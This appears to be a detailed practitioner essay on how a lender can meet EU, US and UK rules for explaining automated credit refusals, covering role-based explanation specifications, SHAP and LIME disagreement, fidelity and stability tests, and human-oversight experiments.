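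California's privacy statute, however, exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That Act covers most consumer loan applications, so the Californian rules may hardly affect the lender's refusals but still apply to software that screens its job applicants. The question about the decision has to come first because a company can be exempt for one decision and covered for another.

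In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on solely automated decisions in February 2026, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A lender may now refuse loans automatically, but it must give people information about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

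### Drafting the list with software

Collecting duties from this many statutes is slow, but software can produce a first draft. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, July 2026) presents Reg2Req, a tool that splits a law into clauses and uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to mark those that imply something a software system must do. It then turns each marked clause into one or more requirements, with a plain-language explanation.

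The AI Act yielded 574 clauses and 643 requirements. The marking agreed with human labels on 80% of the clauses, and nearly all the errors were clauses that the model flagged unnecessarily. Such errors are less serious in a checklist than omissions, because an extra item wastes only a few minutes, while a missing one may lead to a fine. Six engineers rated the results out of 5, giving the explanations 4.94 for clarity but the requirements only 3.54 for correctness, the lowest score. One requirement from the GDPR was simply that the system respect "the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4".

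Nair and Anish then showed five requirements to 25 practitioners, most of them software developers, first without the explanations and then with them. Average comprehension rose from 3.29 to 4.17 out of 5, and confidence in acting on a requirement rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The share of cases in which participants spotted a concern or ambiguity rose from 40% to 59%. However, participants rated their own comprehension, and nobody tested it. They also read the same five requirements twice, with no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from the second reading. Greater confidence is also a risk when correctness is the weak point, because a clear explanation can make a wrong requirement more persuasive.

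The tool also reads each clause separately and leaves out the preamble. It would therefore miss the puzzle over Article 86, which depends on three articles at once, and the exemption for later copies of an old model. It might also omit a duty to appoint a trained overseer, because that isn't a requirement for software. The lender can use such a tool for a draft, but a lawyer should check the cross-references, exceptions and dates. The table that links each requirement to its source clause is worth recreating by hand, because participants rated it the most useful feature. If every line in the lender's list has an article number, working through the next amendment will take hours instead of weeks.

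### Should duties attach to the system or to the decision?

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties concern the system, and the provider must meet them before anyone uses it. Colorado's 2024 act had similar duties, but the state has since replaced them with duties towards the person who is refused.

Supporters of system-level duties can point out that individuals see too little. The Commission justifies the AI Act partly by arguing that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Duties at the point of decision also depend on people using their rights. If one in a hundred refused applicants asks the lender for a review, reviewers will see only 120 of the year's 12,000 refusals.

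The case against system-level duties is partly about cost. Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. The European Union concedes in the amendment that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, although it attributes this more to delays with standards and authorities than to the duties themselves. The other argument is that a refused applicant can act on a letter giving the true reasons but gets nothing from technical documentation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry similarly says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people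 often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Neither argument requires giving up system-level duties, and the AI Act contains both these and duties to explain individual decisions.

Colorado's approach will leave systematic errors in place if few people complain, or if their complaints don't reveal the faults that affect everyone else. The lender should test its system and give each refused applicant the true reasons, even where the law requires only one.

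The table assigns each duty to a document. The last column contains the fewest duties for a deployer, so the lender will have to write much of its evaluation report without a specific legal requirement. Discrimination law still gives it a strong reason to write those parts, as Earnest's settlement showed. Under strict conditions, the EU amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

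| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Applies from | Explanation specification | Recourse playbook | Harm-linked evaluation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Provider, to authorities | 2 December 2027 | None | None | Signed test reports; accuracy by group |
| EU, Article 13: instructions for use | Provider, to deployer | 2 December 2027 | How to interpret a score | None | Accuracy and known limitations |
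| EU, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | Provider designs it; deployer staffs it | 2 December 2027 | What the overseer must understand | Who may override, and when | None |
| EU, Article 26: monitoring, logs and notice | Deployer, to applicants, provider and regulator | 2 December 2027 | Notice that the lender uses AI | Logs for reviewing a case | Monitoring results; when to suspend use |
| EU, Article 86: explanation on request | Deployer, to affected person | Formally 2 August 2026; probably 2 December 2027 in practice | The system's role and the decision's main elements | How to ask, and who answers | None |
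| Colorado: technical documentation | Developer, to deployer | 1 January 2027 | Intended uses | Instructions for human review | Known limitations |
| Colorado: notices, correction and review | Deployer, to consumer | 1 January 2027 | Notice of use; description within 30 days of an adverse decision | Access to data, correction, human review | None |
| Colorado: records for three years | Developer and deployer, to the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | Copies of notices | Log of requests and outcomes | Any test used to show compliance |
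| California: automated decisions, where no exemption applies | Deployer, to consumer | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; explanation on request | Opt-out or human appeal | None |
| US federal credit law | Lender, to applicant | In force | Specific principal reasons | How to dispute a credit report | None |
| UK: solely automated significant decisions | Deployer, to affected person | In force | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention, contestation | None |

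## Writing an explanation specification for each role

The statutes require "specific" reasons or "clear and meaningful" explanations, and someone at the lender has to decide what that means for the letters it sends. An explanation specification records those decisions as requirements, which in software engineering are statements of what a system or an organisation must do, precise enough for someone else to check.

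### Why such requirements come out untestable

Engineers find requirements about explanations unusually hard to write. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck as they tried to write such requirements for a real driver-assistance feature. The practitioners thought aloud as they collected needs, turned them into written requirements and checked the result, using three established techniques for each step.

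The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. During brainstorming, they drifted towards performance and safety, which they already knew how to measure. When writing the requirements, they mixed explainability with transparency, fairness and accountability, and were unsure how to make any of it measurable. They then had no criteria for checking the requirements, so they often discussed wording and neglected whether the explanation would help anybody understand or decide. Participants who tried to check the requirements against regulations struggled with abstract legal terms and had no legal expert to ask.

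These preliminary findings come from one company, so they can't show how common the problem is. The sequence is believable, though. If nobody has agreed who will use an explanation and for what, careful drafting later won't produce a test for it.

### What a drafting guideline can fix

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (June 2026) present a guideline for drafting explainability requirements. They screened 70 papers, kept eight core sources and interviewed three developers, which gave them 24 candidate properties of a good requirement. They removed three that overlapped with others or concerned something other than wording, then asked 20 practitioners to rate and rank the remaining 21. The guideline includes ten of these: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity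 and completeness.

Several of these amount to advice to write short, plain sentences. For a lender, completeness, verifiability and singularity are probably the most useful. A complete requirement states who acts, what triggers the action, what happens and what should result. A verifiable requirement has a measurable criterion. A singular one covers a single point, so that success on one point can't conceal failure on another.

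The team also built the guideline into a drafting tool that uses a language model, and six practitioners wrote requirements with and without the tool. The tool cut the average time from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen developers then rated the quality of the requirements, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The practitioners used the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment does not show whether the guideline itself helps.

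One of the weakest requirements written with the tool asked a mathematics app to "provide in-app explanations" that would make its interface easier to understand. It did not identify the confusing parts of the interface, when the explanations should appear, or how anyone would know that they had worked. A lender's version of the same mistake would be:

> The lender gives refused applicants an appropriate explanation of the decision.

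Like "We treat applicants fairly", this can't be disproved. A testable version needs several requirements:

1. The refusal letter lists the factors on which the applicant lost points against the reference applicant defined in this specification, largest loss first.
2. For each factor, the letter gives the value on file, such as "18 months in your current job".
3. The letter gives the month and creditor of every missed payment on file.
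4. The lender sends the letter within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

An auditor with the archive of letters and the application files can check each of these separately.

Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness and audience orientation (whether a requirement suits the people it is for) because nobody can judge either from the text of a requirement alone. They left out correctness even though the practitioners ranked it among the most important properties. A specification organised by role has to supply both, so it needs other fields in addition to a well-formed sentence.

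### Role, decision and purpose

Each entry in the specification has eleven fields: role, decision or behaviour to be explained, purpose, content, timing, form, method, required fidelity, acceptance test, owner, and what the organisation may withhold.

The role should describe someone's position in relation to the decision. "Customers" is too broad, since a refused applicant and a borrower in arrears need different information. The lender should also define the decision broadly enough to include the terms it offers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that in Colorado an adverse outcome includes materially less favourable terms, so a lender that charges some approved applicants more because of a low score may owe them explanations. Staff who watch the whole system usually need an explanation of a pattern in its behaviour, such as a refusal rate that rises from 30% to 34% in a month.

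The purpose field states what the reader should be able to do after reading the explanation. A refused applicant has to check the facts and decide whether to object, reapply or accept the refusal. The underwriter has to decide whether to override the score. "To increase trust" is a poor entry because a persuasive but false explanation would satisfy it.

### Content: what belongs in the explanation

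A long-standing checklist for content comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which wrote *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation:

- rationale: why the system produced this result;
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review;
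- data: what data went into the decision and where it came from;
- fairness: what the organisation did to prevent biased results;
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is;
- impact: what effects the organisation expected the system to have on people.

The guidance also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of the process around it. An applicant mostly needs the outcome explained, with the rationale, the data and a person to contact, while an auditor needs the process explained. The guidance is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a lender should use the six types as headings but not assume that they reflect current UK law. The headings also provide no test of whether an explanation works, since an organisation can complete all six and still leave the applicant confused.

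Colorado has drafted something much closer to a full specification. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed as a draft in August 2026, would require a notice after an adverse outcome to give the principal reasons "with specificity". A reference to internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a principal reason rests on an inference, such as a rejected job applicant's socioeconomic status that the employer inferred from work history and location, the notice would have to identify the inference and the personal data behind it. If a reason rests on a score, the notice would have to disclose the score and the data that produced it. The notice would also have to state which factors, if any, led to automatic denial and, if information was missing, what the deployer would have needed.

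Under the draft, a deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons also does not comply, even if nobody understands the model. The lender therefore has to ask its provider, before signing, whether the model infers anything about applicants while producing its output.

The draft requires less specificity than it seems to, since it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the master's student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, objects that naming a category of data does not tell people what to investigate. In Thornhill's example, an applicant who sees that the record shows four months of relevant experience against a criterion of twelve can dispute the record or the way the employer applied the criterion. The objection is right and easy to act on. The lender already has the figure of 18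 months, and printing it lets an applicant who has been in the job for four years notice the error.

Most of these content rules would not bind the lender when it refuses a personal loan. Under the draft, a creditor that sends the notice required by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would only have to add instructions for getting more information about the system and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The federal notice gives the reasons. The full Colorado rules would apply when no such notice is sent, as in the draft's example of a bank that refers card debt to collections. The lender can still use the wording on inferences in all its letters. It should be more careful with a sample notice that gives a tenant's risk score of 82 out of 100 as the principal reason, since a score alone won't satisfy Regulation B.

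The department revised the draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) describes and objects to parts of the revision on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The start date is still 1 January 2027, and deployers must still name every source of personal data. They must also give the final score to anyone who asks for their data, though that person can't demand a correction to it. The revision also presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. A deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The lender's specification should still cover refusals in which an underwriter looked at the score and agreed with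 it.

Crenshaw wants deployers to name only categories of sources. By contrast, counsel for the privacy group EPIC said at the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Because both sides want changes, each entry should record which draft it follows, so that the owner can find the affected entries when the final text is published.

### Timing and form

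Explanations lose much of their value if they arrive late, and when they are needed depends on their purpose. An underwriter needs one before the refusal goes out. Applicants may need two. Colorado, for example, requires a general notice, which can be a prominent public one, and a detailed notice after an adverse outcome. A refusal letter that meets the federal deadline will also meet Colorado's.

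An entry about form can be specific enough to enforce, unlike a requirement for a "user-friendly format". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, for example, would require delivery by two methods, such as e-mail and post, if the deployer has two, and at least 12-point type on paper. The deployer would also have to use the language in which it ordinarily deals with the person, and online notices would have to follow recognised accessibility standards.

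### Method and fidelity: largest loss compared with whom?

The method field states how the lender works out the reasons. Requiring the letter to name the factor that lost the applicant the most points is not enough, because points lost are always measured against some other applicant, and the choice of that applicant can change which factor the letter names.

The refused applicant uses 60% of their card limits, has been in their job for 18 months and has one missed payment, which gives a score of 396. We could compare them with three possible reference applicants. The best possible applicant scores 680. An average approved applicant uses 25% of their limits, has been in their job for 40 months and has no missed payments, and scores 560 − 75 + 80 = 565. An applicant who only just passed uses 50%, has been in their job for 50 months and has no missed payments, and scores 560 − 150 + 100 = 510.

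| Points lost by the refused applicant | Against the best possible | Against an average approved applicant | Against one who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 180 | 105 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 84 | 44 | 64 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total gap | 284 | 169 | 114 |
| Main reason | Card utilisation | Card utilisation | Time in current job |

The model, the applicant and the score are the same in every column. In this example, applicants who only just pass tend to have a fair amount of card debt offset by a long time in the job, so the refused applicant's short time in the job stands out in comparison. Neither answer is false, but a lender that hasn't specified which comparison to use could let each loan officer pick one, or pick the reason least likely to provoke a complaint, and every letter would be defensible on its own.

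Comparing a refused applicant with the best possible applicant is simplest, but it favours factors with a wide range. Under the formula, an applicant can lose up to 300 points for card utilisation but at most 120 for time in the job. The average approved applicant is a stable reference because the lender approves 28,000 people a year. Most refused people want to know what separated them from someone who got the loan, and a comparison with an applicant who only just passed comes closest to telling them.

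For American applicants, the official commentary on Regulation B has long allowed lenders that use scoring systems to compare an applicant with either the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. A comparison with the average approved applicant is neither of the two listed methods, and in this example it puts a different reason first. The lender should therefore use the applicant who only just passed as the comparison, define that applicant as the average of everyone who scored between 500 and 520, and state how often it will recalculate the average.

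The lender can do all of this without the formula by resubmitting the refused application with one value changed at a time. With utilisation at 50%, the score is 426, which is 30 points higher. With 50 months in the job it is 460, and without the missed payment it is 416. The provider may offer a quicker way, since Colorado's August draft says a developer's instructions should, as appropriate, explain how to determine the primary factors behind an output.

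Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system did. For this model the lender can require an exact match, because the three losses add up to the whole gap (30 + 64 + 20 = 114). In many real models the factors interact. For example, a missed payment might count for more when the credit cards are near their limits, and then the separate changes won't add up to the gap. The specification should state how the lender divides the difference among the factors and how large a remainder it will accept before a person must review the case.

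Fidelity also limits how much the letter can leave out. If the lender named only the two largest factors, the applicant could reach 50% utilisation and 50 months in the job and still fail with a score of 490, because the missed payment would remain on file. The missed payment comes last in every comparison, but here it makes the difference between refusal and approval, and if the record is false, the applicant has to know about it. So the letter should list all three factors. When a model has hundreds of inputs, a letter can't list them all, so the specification needs a rule for where to stop.

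### Acceptance test and owner

The acceptance test depends on the explanation's purpose. If applicants are supposed to check the facts, the lender should give some of them a letter with a wrong entry and count how many notice. If underwriters are supposed to catch bad scores, the lender should plant some and see whether they do. Asking readers whether they liked the explanation doesn't test either of these. The specification should set the pass mark, perhaps eight readers in ten, before the first result comes in, because almost any result looks acceptable to the team that wrote the letter.

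Each entry also needs one owner with the authority to change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring case in which an organisation had formally designated two overseers. Writing down their roles and decision thresholds revealed that each might leave the responsibility to the other. The same can happen with a letter when the legal department writes the text and the data team supplies the figures.

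### What the organisation may withhold

An entry on withholding should name the item, the legal ground for withholding it, and what the reader gets instead. Colorado's August draft has similar rules. A developer may withhold trade secrets and legally protected information, but it must state the legal authority for doing so. For a trade secret, it must also supply enough information in another form to meet its duty. A deployer that withholds something from a consumer on these grounds must tell the consumer.

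A few letters that list the points lost for each factor would reveal the lender's formula. If a letter showed that the applicant lost 30 points for using 60% of their credit limits where the reference applicant used 50%, anyone could work out that each percentage point lowers the score by 3 points. The lender can instead give the order of the factors and the values on file, and keep the points in its records for the underwriter and the auditor. The applicant loses some detail but can still check every fact. Businesses and the drafters of Colorado's rules disagree about whether applicants should also see the score itself.

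### The overseer's entry

Overseers need the most detailed entry because they have to act on the explanation before the decision is final. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting human oversight, developed from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. The template first covers the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. It then covers the corresponding goals, tools, staff and rules of the oversight, and finally how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

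The template calls for separate descriptions for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time, and compliance oversight. At the lender, the underwriter oversees single outputs in real time and the risk staff look for patterns. They need different explanations, and a single dashboard for both would probably overwhelm the underwriter with averages.

According to the framework, monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available, overseers notice it, and they interpret it correctly. A screen that shows only the number 396 doesn't give the underwriter the relevant information. The underwriter's entry should require the inputs with their sources and dates, the distance from the pass mark, the points lost on each factor, and a warning where an input conflicts with documents the applicant sent. To interpret this information correctly, the underwriter also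 needs to know how often each kind of record has turned out to be wrong.

Whether the underwriter notices errors depends partly on workload. Reviewing 230 refusals a week at ten minutes each would take about 38 hours, which is one person's entire job. The specification can direct the underwriter to cases where a likely error would change the result, such as scores from 480 to 499 with a missed payment on file. The underwriter then needs the authority to act on what the screen shows. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

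Trials of the template in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis exposed gaps in responsibility and support, which supports its use as a planning tool. The trials did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards, and planting errors would test that better. Explanations also don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention, according to the framework itself.

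### The specification for all five roles

The table fills in the remaining fields for the lender, with one column for each role.

| Field | Refused applicant | Overseer (underwriter) | Lender's risk staff | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or behaviour | This refusal | This score | Patterns across refusals | How the lender produces scores, letters and overrides | How the lender meets its duties |
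| Purpose | Check the facts; object, reapply or leave it | Decide whether to override | Decide whether to change or suspend the model | Test the lender's claims | Judge compliance |
| Content | Factors in order; values on file; details of missed payments; contact for review | Inputs with source and date; distance from 500; points lost; conflicts with documents | Refusals, reasons, overrides and errors, by month and group | Each version of the specification; files; letters; reference applicant | The same evidence, arranged by legal duty |
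| Timing | Within 30 days of a complete application | Before the decision | Monthly, and after any model change | At each audit | On request |
| Form | Plain letter, by post and e-mail | One screen per case | Short report with figures | Access to stored records | Written file with an index |
| Method | Resubmission, compared with an applicant who only just passed | The same | Totals from the decision log | Fresh resubmission of a sample | Results from the lender and the auditor |
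| Required fidelity | Order matches the resubmitted scores | Losses add up to the gap | Totals match the log | Rerun reproduces the stored reasons | Every statement leads to a record |
| Acceptance test | Readers name the main reason and spot a wrong entry | Underwriters find planted errors | Staff detect a planted shift in old data | A second auditor gets the same result | An outsider can trace each duty to its evidence |
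| Owner | Head of lending | Head of underwriting | Head of model risk | Compliance officer | Compliance officer |
| May withhold | Formula; points for each factor | Formula, which the lender does not have | The same | Personal details that the audit does not need | Only what the law protects |

The specification lists the same method for the applicant and the underwriter, and the lender should check that its software uses that method for both. If the underwriter's screen instead compared applicants with the average approved applicant, it would put card utilisation first, while the letter put time in the job first. An applicant who phoned about the refusal would then hear a different main reason from the one in the letter.

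## Testing whether the explanations are accurate and useful

If the letter and the underwriter's screen use the same method, they will agree, but both could still be wrong. The lender therefore has to test whether an explanation matches what the system did and, separately, whether it helps its reader do the task it is for. A complete list of 200 weighted inputs would match a model perfectly but help hardly any applicant, and a short, clear letter can give the wrong reason.

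Neither test shows that the decision was right. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues trained a small credit model that labelled 59 of 200 test loans as bad risks, but 38 of those were good. An explanation of any of those 38 mistakes could have matched the model exactly.

### Fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

An explanation implies predictions about the model, which the lender can check by resubmitting files with one value changed. If a letter lists time in the job as the first reason, replacing that value with the reference applicant's should raise the score more than doing the same for any other factor.

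1. Draw 200 refusals at random from files that nobody used to build or tune the explanation method.
2. In each file, replace one value at a time with the reference applicant's, resubmit the file, and record how far the score rises.
3. Rank the factors by the size of the rise and compare the ranking with the order in the letter.
4. Divide the number of letters that match by 200.

If 190 of 200 match, fidelity is 95%, and someone has to find out what went wrong in the other ten. The test is most informative when the reasons come from another source, such as a loan officer or the provider's software.

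Some methods explain a model with a simpler one that imitates it. Fidelity is the share of applicants not used to fit the simpler model for whom the two models give the same result. A high overall figure can hide important errors. The lender approves 70% of applicants, so a simpler model that predicted approval for everyone would agree with the lender's model 70% of the time. A formula that ignored missed payments would agree much more often, but would still give the wrong result for applicants with scores from 480 to 499 who were refused because of a single missed payment. The lender should report agreement separately for refusals and for scores near the pass mark.

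A letter can also describe the model accurately and still mislead. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models into one credit scorer, using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in importance because another input, an internal loan grade, already reflected the applicant's credit history. Letters based on these figures would hardly ever mention a default, even where it had lowered the grade. When an input is itself a score, the lender should trace it to the facts behind it.

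### Why SHAP and LIME can give different reasons

Software usually works out the reasons for an output with a feature-attribution method, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed. The best known are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP starts from a reference applicant or group and switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. It averages each input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs could be switched, which matters when inputs interact. Suppose the model took a further 30 points off anyone who had both a missed payment and card utilisation above 55%. Raising utilisation from 50% to 60% first would lower the score by 30 points, and adding the missed payment would then lower it by 50. In the opposite order, the missed payment would lower it by 20 and utilisation by 60. SHAP gives the averages, 45 for utilisation and 35 for the missed payment, which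 add up to the full 80-point drop.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this approach to refusal reasons, and its reference group is the applicants who passed. It also warns that the figure for a group of inputs is not generally the sum of the figures for its members, so a lender that wants to print "credit history" as one reason has to switch the whole group at once.

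LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application, records the model's outputs, and fits a straight-line formula to them, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In one common setting, each coefficient shows how the score changes when an input rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Assume that the standard deviations among the lender's applicants are 25 percentage points for utilisation, 20 months for time in the job and 0.5 for missed payments. For the applicant who scored 396, the original formula gives these results:

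| Factor | SHAP, compared with an applicant who only just passed | LIME, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −30 | −75 |
| Time in current job | −64 | +40 |
| Missed payment | −20 | −10 |

SHAP ranks time in the job first, LIME ranks card utilisation first, and they give time in the job opposite signs. Both columns are correct. SHAP compares this applicant with the reference applicant, so the sign is negative because this applicant has 18 months in the job and the reference applicant has 50. LIME measures how sensitive the score is to each input, so the sign is positive because more months raise anyone's score.

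Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define several measures of such disagreement. Take the top k factors from each explanation:

- feature agreement = factors on both lists ÷ k
- rank agreement = factors in the same position on both lists ÷ k
- sign agreement = factors on both lists with the same sign ÷ k

With k = 2, the example scores 1 for feature agreement, 0 for rank agreement and 0.5 for sign agreement.

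Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into this. The team also compared six methods on real data and found stronger disagreement on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants than on criminal-justice records with fewer inputs. When the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or expressed uncertainty about what to do. On Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but ordered them so differently that any agreement in the ranking could have been chance. SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. On images, however, Krishna and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

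Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods make different assumptions about what to compare with and how to treat a missing input. They want anyone who reports an attribution to report its assumptions too. For a refusal letter, SHAP fits better, because the lender's specification already calls for a comparison with someone who got the loan. Averaging the two methods is a poor compromise. Pratama and Tseng did this in their own system and concluded that the resulting order is "not the consensus of anything".

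### Stability: do similar cases get similar reasons?

SHAP and LIME often rely on random sampling, so explaining the same file twice can produce different figures. The lender has to measure this noise before it can interpret any other difference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured it for 120 people in a census dataset. Patel kept the model fixed but grouped people's ages into broad bands, then checked whether the weight given to age changed by more than it did between repeated runs on the original data. It did in all six main comparisons for SHAP but in only two for LIME, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run.

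In Patel's experiment, the figures changed but the order of the factors hardly did. This is another reason to print the order in the letter and keep the points on file. Patel also found that LIME's formula fitted the model equally well throughout, so a fidelity score alone would not have revealed the change.

Stability across similar applicants is harder to interpret. An applicant with 18 months in the job loses 64 points for job tenure compared with the reference applicant. At 71% utilisation, the same applicant loses 63 points for card debt, so the letter lists job tenure first. At 72%, the loss for card debt is 66 points, so the letter lists card debt first. Both letters are right. The lender should therefore count a changed order as a failure only if the factors were clearly separated, say by more than ten points.

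An unstable explanation may also be an accurate account of an unstable model. In Pratama and Tseng's system, similar applicants received very different explanations, but changing the inputs by about 1% also moved the predicted probability of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average. Smoothing the explanations would have hidden the model's instability. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management (2025)* reports that, in Taiwanese credit-card data, the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks across different models, while those in the middle changed rank. The second and third reasons in a letter therefore probably need more checking than the first.

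### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Show me the evidence* (2026), in reviewing work on AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Explanations are supposed to reduce over-reliance, but they can increase it by making wrong answers more convincing. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Human-AI teams were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence level.

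Newer experiments suggest that an explanation's content matters a lot. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI was not very confident. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference too small to count as an effect. Other kinds of help did more good when the AI was right but more harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

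*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people more accurate on the questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the others. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

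*AI Knows Best?* (2025), however, cites a study in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when the AI was unreliable. Explanations can also fail because people don't read them closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that, contrary to the researchers' assumption, participants did not read every explanation in detail.

Most of these people were not judging loans, and the two experiments with separate results for right and wrong answers concentrated on cases where the AI was unsure. Still, the results are a good reason to show the underwriter the payslip next to the recorded employment date before showing the score. An underwriter who first sees "refuse, mainly because of time in the job" may look only for facts that support refusal.

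Refused applicants differ from overseers because they know their own history but little about credit scoring. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes people affected by a decision as having little technical or specialist knowledge, and recommends explanations that help them act. This is sensible design advice, but neither it nor an experiment on overseers can show whether applicants act on the explanations they receive. The lender therefore has to test its letters on people like its applicants.

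### Turning an experiment into an acceptance test

Suppose eight members of the lending staff each review 60 old applications, 30 with the proposed explanation screen and 30 with only the score and the file. Half of them start with the screen, and the files switch places between the two groups, so that neither practice nor an easy batch favours one version. Ten files in each set of 30 contain a planted error big enough to change the result, such as 18 months in the job on file and 48 on the payslip. Staff flag any file they believe is wrong. These are invented results:

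| Result | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 36 of 80 (45%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Correct files wrongly flagged | 16 of 160 (10%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |

The lower row is essential because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore calls for measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Before the test, the lender might require that the explanation raise the catch rate by at least 15 percentage points and the rate of false flags by no more than five. This screen narrowly passes. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point improvement runs from about 5 to 35 points, and would probably be wider after allowing for differences between the eight reviewers. Adding reviewers would improve the estimate more than adding files.

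The test also contains far more errors than real work does. If 2% of the lender's 230 weekly refusals are wrong, there are about five wrong refusals and 225 correct ones. The explanation would then help staff catch roughly one more error a week, but they would also wrongly flag about 11 more correct refusals. If each flag leads to a ten-minute second check, the extra false flags take less than two hours a week, which is well worth it. If a flag led straight to approval, the lender would lend to about 11 more people a week whom it should have refused.

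People also check more carefully when they know they are being tested. So once the screen is in use, the lender should occasionally plant an error in the ordinary queue and have a second person stop the file before any letter goes out. If nobody catches a certain kind of planted error, the lender should not blame the staff before checking that the screen shows the document that would reveal it.

To test explanations for applicants, the lender can recruit recent credit applicants and give each one a fictional person's bank records and refusal letter. Half the letters give the reason as "payment history", and the other half name the month and creditor of the missed payment. For half the readers in each group, the missed payment is false. The lender then counts how many readers dispute the false entry, how many dispute the true one, and how many can name the main reason for the refusal. A letter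 that leads everyone to dispute the entry, whether it is true or false, doesn't help applicants identify errors.

### Language models' stated reasons

A lender can use a language model to turn a scoring model's figures into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tested this by giving a small model (2.7 billion parameters) the main factors and an instruction to describe them. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000. The letter left out the size of the loan, which was by far the biggest factor. It also cited the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons against the applicant, though all three had lowered the estimated risk. One case shows that such errors can happen but not how often, and a larger model may well do better.

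Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught the fault. Every factor in the letter must be among those supplied, its stated direction must match the figures, and the letter must include the biggest factor. If a letter fails any check, the software sends a fixed template instead. These checks cost almost nothing, so lenders should use them.

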